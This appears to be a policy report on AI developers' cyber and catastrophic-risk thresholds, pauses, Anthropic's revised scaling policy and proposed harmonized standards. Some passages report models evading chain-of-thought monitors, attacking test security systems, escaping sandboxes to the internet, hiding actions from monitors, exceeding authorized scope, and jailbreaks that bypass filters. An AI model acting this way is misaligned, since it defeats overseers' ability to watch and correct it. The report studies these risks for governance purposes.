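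Controlling who can use a model may be more practical than withholding its cyber capabilities from everyone, but the controls have to work very well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from an estimate that cybercrime already causes $500 billion in harm a year. It calculates that keeping the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require limiting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. The estimate of existing harm could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves, so the result can serve as a rough target for safeguards but is a poor forecast of damage.

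### Different responses to similar models

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave it and GPT-5.2-Codex 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the attacks at least once, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

A High rating requires safeguards, so OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly harmful requests and monitored conversations in real time. A fast classifier flagged material about cybersecurity, and a slower model determined whether to block the answer. Security professionals could apply to a program called Trusted Access for Cyber to use models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and added protections with GPT-5.5 because it was better at searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale.

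GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 15 simulated attacks, so those tests could no longer do much to rule out the Critical level. OpenAI relied more on a test in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model found promising leads but never produced a complete, working exploit. OpenAI thought the model was weakest at judging which leads to pursue and turning them into something usable.

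This was a reasonable argument that GPT-5.5 was below Critical, but it was also cause for concern, because the model could do most of the work and had one main bottleneck left. OpenAI had no formal level between High and Critical that would have required it to start preparing stricter safeguards.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy said that AI-assisted cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, still had no cyber threshold. Even so, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 companies in April, a tighter restriction than the company with a cyber threshold had imposed.

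This was partly because Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, but on some tests the two models were close. Irregular, a security company, tests how often models can complete long, complicated attacks, and confirmed to Epoch AI that its scores are comparable across developers. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 29.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder reports that XBOW, another security company, found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. Some critics called Anthropic's restrictions overblown or dismissed them as publicity.

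Anthropic's decision shows that a developer can respond without a threshold. But outsiders could not have known beforehand what test result would lead to the restriction, or used the policy to check when Anthropic was entitled to lift it. The restriction could also help only temporarily. Lyptus found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, defenders have roughly half a year before attackers can download a similar model.

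Google DeepMind had a critical level for cyberattacks and an alert threshold below it. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0% on Irregular's test, so the alert seems to have come while the company's models were still far from completing long attacks on their own. Alerts are meant to come early, but Google DeepMind could still decide afterwards how to respond.

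### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company began strengthening its safeguards before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for biology with ChatGPT agent a year earlier.

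Tests over the next few weeks provided the proof. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in part of a web browser. Some of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and in each it found flaws and combined them into a working attack.

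On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. The threshold covers a model that can create such exploits in "many" well-defended critical systems, and the company had described only a few. It could have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold, so it seems to have interpreted the threshold cautiously.

The table compares what OpenAI's 2025 framework required at this level with what the company did.

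| Requirement for a Critical model | OpenAI's actions |
|---|---|
| Sufficient safeguards during development | From August 7, isolated testing, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of Astra's actions; a pause for internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls |
| No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | A two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident, then smaller-scale work; a large training run on hold until August 28 |
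| Sufficient safeguards before release | Better training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers, monitoring that can stop the model, and limited access to advanced cyber work |

OpenAI can make a good case that it met these requirements. It restarted the large training run four days before designating Astra as Critical, but said it had already put new safety and security requirements in place. But as is usual under these frameworks, the company was judging its own compliance.

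The requirement for safeguards during development also took effect too late. Astra acquired its abilities before the tests found them, so OpenAI developed it for some time without the controls it later considered necessary. OpenAI could have avoided this only by setting a trigger level far enough below Critical that the controls would be ready before Astra's training.

On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted only the model's most advanced cyber features, which initially went to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier. OpenAI planned to offer them to more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

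The safety of the broad release therefore depends on stopping other users from reaching those features. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once 59% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid losing their account.

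OpenAI also had to stop Astra from attacking systems on its own. In one set of tests, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there, so any misbehavior might be harder to catch. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

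### Whether thresholds gave earlier notice

The table puts the measurements, thresholds and responses in order.

| Date | Measurement | Threshold status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of 8 months | No model rated High by OpenAI | None tied to the estimate |
| February 2026 | AISI revises its estimate to 4.7 months; GPT-5.3-Codex completes 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High; Anthropic drops its cyber category | OpenAI applies its safeguards for High models |
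| Early April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Anthropic has no cyber threshold | Anthropic gives access to about 50 companies |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 finishes the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to its system card | OpenAI rates it High and rules out Critical | OpenAI releases it with added safeguards |
| May 2026 | A newer Mythos Preview finishes 6 of 10; AISI reports that both models exceeded its trends | Unchanged | AISI develops harder tests |
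| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI reports large advances in Astra's coding and cyber abilities | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI tightens controls and pauses some work |
| September 1–3, 2026 | Astra exploits previously unknown flaws in well-defended software | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | OpenAI releases Astra broadly but limits advanced cyber access |
| December 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra complete AISI's hardest simulation | GPT-6 Astra is already Critical | AISI plans to test other companies' models |

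The trend was the earliest general warning. By November, AISI had estimated that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had estimated a faster pace, though it didn't publish that estimate until May. But AISI cautions that its data cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold. Developers also can't work out from a doubling time which safeguards to build.

OpenAI's High threshold also provided a useful early warning. When the company applied it in February, GPT-5.3-Codex completed only about 11 of the 32 steps on average and had never finished the attack. The more precise rule in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which requires a complete attack, would not have triggered a response until April, about two months after OpenAI's loosely worded threshold did.

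The Critical threshold came with much less warning. OpenAI ruled out that GPT-5.5 had reached it on April 23, could not rule this out for Astra 106 days later, and released Astra 27 days after that. At AISI's February rate, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of only about 1.7 in 106 days, well inside the margin of 3.8 in the earlier example, where safeguards take six months to build. Task length is an imperfect measure of progress towards the Critical level, but OpenAI could have used the trend to see that a model with one main bottleneck left was too close to that level. It would then have had reason to start building Critical safeguards in April, more than three months before it announced them.

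## Choosing a response and keeping to it

How early a developer has to start work depends on the response. A developer can stop a training run the same day it decides to, but it may need years to protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. Responses also differ in how much they cost and whether the developer can undo them.

### The possible responses

The table runs roughly from the lightest response to the heaviest. The lead times are rough estimates.

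| Response | Main costs | Lead time | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Computing power; interruptions to legitimate work | Weeks to months, or longer if it takes new research | It can loosen or remove a filter at any time |
| Vetted access | Staff to check applicants; legitimate users who don't qualify | Weeks to months | It can widen or withdraw access, but users keep what they have already learned |
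| Protection of weights | Security staff, new equipment, slower research | Months for basic protection, years for protection against the strongest states | It can relax the controls, but cannot recover stolen weights |
| Withholding release | Lost revenue | None | It can release the model later |
| Pausing development | Idle researchers and computers; ground lost to competitors | None | It can resume, but cannot recover the lost time |

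In the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a model uses, so monitoring models that used 40% of a company's computing power would add 8% to the company's total.

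Safeguards can also interfere with users' legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might stop long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Vetted access creates a more awkward problem, because it excludes some people who are trying to prevent attacks. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would keep some businesses and agencies from fixing their own vulnerabilities.

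A pause is usually the most expensive response per week, but it is one of the few a developer can start immediately, so it can cover the time until slower safeguards are ready. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. A company that starts its safeguards three months late may have to pause for about three months.

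### Why publishing weights is final

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct many of its mistakes. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can block it for every user that day, close the accounts that used it, or withdraw the model. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights, because they can run the old version on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

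Asking people to delete their copies would not help much. If 1,000 people had downloaded the weights and each had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who kept a copy could publish the weights again.

A model can also become more dangerous after release as people find better ways to use it. Suppose a model is 20% below a trigger level when its developer publishes the weights, and better tools later raise its measured ability by 30%. The model is now 4% above the trigger level (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If the developer had kept the weights, it could now add safeguards.

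Publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model closely and lets companies run it on private data. It adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available for download. But because nobody can reverse the decision, a developer should leave a larger safety margin before publishing weights than before offering the same model through its own service.

### A target that Anthropic met and one it could not

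Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To do this, Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it has continued to improve them since May 2025.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making this happen. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and he saw that inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into production systems and keep them cheap. Other staff had to handle customers' complaints about false alarms and decide who could have an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published goal that the leadership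 supported gave them a reason to cooperate. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

A commenter on his post doubted that the safeguards would delay a serious attacker much, and estimated that someone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of work. But the example involved a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections did not cover chemical weapons at the time. One of the people behind that jailbreak acknowledged missing this, but said they had later bypassed the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work. They reported the flaw, which has since been fixed.

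Forty hours is not long for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. But another commenter pointed out that an attacker has to send many requests while looking for a jailbreak, which gives monitors a better chance of noticing. Anthropic met its target by building and deploying the safeguards, but it is less clear how much they would hinder a determined attacker.

Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights from theft, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are large files, so a low limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. For instance, a thief who could copy only one gigabyte an hour would need about six weeks to take one terabyte.

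Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by technically skilled employees with authorized access to the weights. Vague safeguards therefore cause the same problem as vague thresholds, because people cannot agree on whether the company has met them. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading of the standard, which covers such theft, unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably meet the looser one even without the limits on data. He also worries that the focus on weights took attention from many small, dull improvements to general security.

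The higher levels would have required much more. RAND's report on securing model weights describes a security standard called SL5, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. As Anthropic notes, RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it would require help from the national security community.

Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protection from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable probability of crossing the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

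The unrealistic target may have done harm before Anthropic dropped it. The commenter who criticized the classifiers had long argued that such security was unachievable, but Anthropic employees replied that the company was on track. The commenter says people without a background in computer security relied on these assurances, for example when they argued that American companies had to beat China to powerful AI and dismissed the objection that China would simply steal the weights.

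### Ways to loosen a promise

People who write a policy for future models will get some things wrong, so they need a way to change it. METR lists conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy among the common elements of developers' frameworks. A company whose model reaches a threshold before the required safeguards are in place can therefore pause development or change the policy.

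An escape clause instead keeps the policy in place but lets the company depart from it under stated conditions. METR suggested one in its original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky helped develop. A developer could continue scaling its models if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

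Karnofsky now thinks this wording assumed too much about the evidence. It requires a company to announce an immediate danger of catastrophe, but a company in the grey zone knows only that it can no longer show the danger is low.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

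The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its competitor's level, but it could still allow a large drop. Suppose two careful companies block 99% of dangerous requests, and a third company with an equally capable model blocks only 60%. If both careful companies had this exception, each could lower its standard to just above 60%, provided it judged that attackers would otherwise use the third company's model. The least careful developer would then largely determine everyone's safeguards. The duty to acknowledge the change at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

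### Anthropic's policy after February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to delay training or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 no longer commits Anthropic to do this unilaterally, which Karnofsky considers the biggest change.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act, but its biological tests didn't clearly show whether a threshold had been reached. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. These problems made each other worse, because Anthropic needed governments'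 help with the strictest safeguards but lacked the evidence to convince them that the safeguards were necessary.

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Instead, it divided the policy into parts:

- Recommendations for the whole industry match levels of ability with the safeguards that Anthropic thinks would adequately manage the risks if every developer adopted them.
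- A separate list covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding and promises to grade openly. One is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models and describe any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

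If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, its Risk Report has to compare the model and its safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. METR's escape clause includes a similar disclosure. But under METR's proposal, a company that continued without adequate safeguards had to invoke an exception, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to continue without breaking its main commitment.

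Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version and had pushed for the change since February 2025, puts more emphasis on flaws in the old policy. He did not see the lack of regulation as recent news or think the risk from existing models had become high. He thought Anthropic had chosen its safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, and had given too little thought to whether it could achieve them. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a five-kilometer run, where someone trying to beat a personal record will probably go faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

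He also says that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for more advanced weapons or automated AI research, could have forced Anthropic to pause alone. This would have seriously damaged the company while, in his view, doing the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

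Karnofsky was defending a policy he had designed, but this part of his account is more believable because he was admitting something unflattering about his employer. It also exposes a general weakness of if-then commitments. When the evidence is ambiguous, a harsher consequence gives the people interpreting it more reason to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold.

Anthropic tried to solve this by making the consequence milder. Another solution is to keep the consequence and let outsiders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky favors external review but is cautious about requiring it soon. An unreasonable reviewer with access to confidential information could do great damage, and Anthropic would struggle to answer publicly without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, partly because many of Anthropic's employees have friends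 in AI safety organizations and may donate to them. Version 3.0 therefore required external review only at a very high level of capability, although Anthropic was already running trials of such reviews.

In June 2026, Anthropic openly admitted that its decision on Mythos 5 was close, which is the kind of frankness Karnofsky hoped for. But the company had just reworded the threshold, so the pressure to stay below it may remain.

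### Objections and Karnofsky's replies

The most personal complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise. The same commenter, who helps run the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

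Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom the commenter had quoted, answered that he had only described the policy, which did say when the company would pause. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the promise and shares them all. The comparison is harsh, since Anthropic published its reasons and had not, in Karnofsky's view, released a high-risk model. But it is right about the main problem, which is that other people make plans based on a commitment because they expect the company to keep it. A company that benefits from their trust owes them more than a reminder that it reserved the right to revise the policy.

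Dropping a promise before it becomes hard to keep may also lead other companies to conclude that such promises are empty. Karnofsky replies that they would have concluded this even more strongly if Anthropic had waited to abandon its policy until just when it was about to matter. He thinks a company that made a commitment only to look good would abandon it at that point. He does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

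This is a good argument for admitting early that a promise will not hold. It is less convincing as an argument that the promise had no value, because the threat of a delay may have motivated people even if they doubted the company would carry it out. Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from having a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

Some people at Anthropic had asked whether the Roadmap could be as effective without the threat. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews to be strong incentives, though he calls it an open question. The earlier example of a product division that could spend $10 million on safeguards to avoid a $50 million delay shows how he could be right. If the division's managers see only a 10% chance that the company will really delay, the threat has an expected cost of $5 million, so they don't build the safeguards.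 A $12 million penalty would be enough if they were 90% sure of it, because its expected cost is $10.8 million. But a company can choose easy goals, and Karnofsky acknowledges that the policy does little to stop companies from publishing a perfunctory Roadmap. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' documents and put pressure on those with weak ones.

Another objection is that a pause by Anthropic could be a credible warning. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026, it would have made the company look deluded and encouraged its competitors, some of which were not far behind. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic would be right to pause alone, and he has described some of them in a private document, but he does not trust himself to define them precisely enough for a commitment. The LessWrong commenter asked him to publish the document. This would be useful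 even without a commitment, because if those circumstances arose and Anthropic did not pause, outsiders could ask why.

The LessWrong commenter made the broadest criticism, that if-then commitments had failed altogether. The commenter argued that AI safety organizations had spent years on tests and conditional promises when they should have asked governments to limit AI development immediately, for example by capping the computing power used in training. Another commenter, who had been more optimistic about these policies, conceded that the critic's view now looked more accurate.

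Karnofsky answers that he always expected these policies to work mainly through regulation, and never made a voluntary pause a core goal. He points out that several laws now require developers to have a safety framework. He also thinks legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, which gives voluntary practices some political value. But he acknowledges that governments have not come close to requiring pauses or specific ambitious safeguards. If-then commitments therefore have a mixed record. They produced the ASL-3 safeguards and influenced transparency law, but Anthropic gave up the promise to pause before it had to keep it.

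### What caused OpenAI's pauses

Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Within months, OpenAI paused parts of its work several times. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
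| After the July incident at Hugging Face | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access; also two weeks of reinforcement learning for models intended for release | The incident |
| From August 7 | Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stricter requirements after both events |
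| September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| From September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's judgment that it needed more time to meet its safety standards |

OpenAI described its two-week pause in slightly different ways. On August 18, it gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it said specifically that the pause followed the incident, and that Astra had not been involved in the incident. The incident was therefore probably the main cause of the pause.

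The pause that began on August 7 has the clearest connection to a written threshold, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, while the rating was still preliminary, the company stopped Astra work that fell short of its stricter requirements. OpenAI said it had followed the same principle for biology in 2025. But the framework did not specify exactly which controls a Critical model needed. OpenAI based them partly on what it had learned at Hugging Face, so the threshold had more influence on when OpenAI acted than on which controls it chose.

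Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that requires monitoring only when a company recognizes a dangerous ability will not help if the company fails to recognize it. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This threshold is simpler to apply because staff only have to compare a model's general ability with that of a known model.

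In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. No capability threshold seems to have triggered the pause. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between machines and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training.

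The pause therefore produced real improvements, but OpenAI decided for itself when they were sufficient. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found a flaw earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

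GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. In November, OpenAI named it as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. That is a problem with the model's behavior rather than a newly discovered ability. The Critical threshold may still have mattered, because OpenAI's framework does not allow it to release such a capable model without sufficient safeguards against unauthorized actions. But the framework did not specify how often a model could exceed its authority before OpenAI had to withhold it, so the decision required judgment.

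Anthropic slowed down too, despite having dropped its promise to pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report relaying TechCrunch, says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. The company said no safety incident prompted the decision. Without a stated trigger, outsiders cannot tell what would lead Anthropic to do the same again.

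All these delays were short. If the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 5% in 11 days and 23% in six weeks. The one pause that clearly followed from a threshold also covered only part of OpenAI's work, so Karnofsky's prediction has mostly held up so far. But even short pauses put a company in close competition at a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for developers to adopt common standards.

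### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had not published the promised update to its Preparedness Framework by December, but it has described parts of its new approach in separate posts. Its September guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, daily operations and investigations of model misbehavior. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

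By November, OpenAI was also training frontier models without live internet access. Its safety reviews now begin before a model moves from research to internal use, much earlier than the framework's safeguards for High models apply. The reviews also consider whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow its reasoning, so they could catch a problem like the one reported with GPT-6.1 Astra.

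But the new process gives outsiders less to check. The 2025 framework gives the Safety Advisory Group a defined role, while the November post says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with it. There is also some doubt about who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described the preparedness team as disbanded in July, while OpenAI says it still exists. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders cannot know which results in the newer safety reviews would require it to stop a training run.

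## Agreeing on the same thresholds across companies and governments

A company can choose its thresholds well, test its models honestly and respond in time, yet prevent little harm if a competitor releases an equally capable model without similar safeguards. Suppose 100 would-be attackers split evenly between the two companies' models, and the first company blocks 49 of its 50 while the competitor blocks none. The first company stops nearly half of all the attackers if those it blocks never switch models, but only delays them a little if they can switch.

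*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Google DeepMind's view that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem. Competition can also lower standards, because a developer with strict thresholds may relax them to keep up with a competitor with looser ones.

When a developer announces that its model is below its threshold, the model may be safer than its competitors' models, or the developer may have set a higher threshold or used a weaker test. Outsiders would have trouble telling which, since each company mostly runs its own private tests.

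### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so.

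This was a strict if-then commitment, but it was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had kept to them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a later METR review of twelve developers' policies, which found that nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Several developers had therefore published policies without the most important parts of the Seoul commitment.

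### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law lets each company set its own thresholds.

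The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. These figures determine which harms a company has to consider, but not how capable a model can be, or how likely the harm can be, before the company has to act.

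SB 53 lets a company disregard the risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss dangerous advice on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives it. This keeps the baseline from drifting, as it does when every company compares its model with the latest ones on the market.

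However, companies can change their thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. For example, it could decide that a model is dangerous only if it gives novices a 50% chance of success rather than 10%, publish its reasons, and then follow the weaker version. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they must follow what they publish.

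Enforcement depends heavily on what the companies disclose. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these internal-use summaries through records requests. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

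Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have given outsiders more information. One analysis for the California State Assembly describes amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what they did about it. A later Assembly analysis records that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

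The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk, normally in terms of what their models can do, and to proceed only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. They must all consider the same four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But each signatory defines its own levels, so two companies could both comply while responding to very different test results.

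In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no institution that could enforce a shared minimum across companies. It identified the EU code and a successor to SB 53 as possible routes to one.

### A common minimum for cyber risk

That paper proposes that every developer accept the same minimum threshold and the same way of measuring it, though any company could set a stricter one. For misuse, it converts the companies' different wordings into expected yearly harm, then looks for a test result that could serve as the trigger.

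For cybercrime, they divide the estimated $500 billion in existing yearly harm among ten types of attack. For one type, phishing for passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. This gives 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion in added harm. Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion.

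The researchers adjust this total for how the developer releases the model.

| Type of release | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with the $1 billion figure in SB 53. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the law's figure applies to a single incident while theirs adds up millions of small crimes over a year.

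Vetted access would be acceptable by this standard, assuming vetting would leave the least skilled attackers with only 0.1% of the access they would have to a public model, and the most skilled with 9%. If vetting let through a little over three times as much at every level of skill, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. The researchers describe these percentages, which they did not measure, as their own priors and as targets for auditors to check.

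Most of their other inputs are also their own estimates. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. For taking over a company's network, they use the 60% success rate that Mythos Preview achieved in AISI's simulation, although the stage-by-stage estimates they borrow from an earlier ransomware study multiply to only 8.4%. They count additional attacks but not higher success rates for existing ones. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, that would add another $16 billion. But the main estimate leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If defenders could offset 75% of the added harm from phishing and other high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

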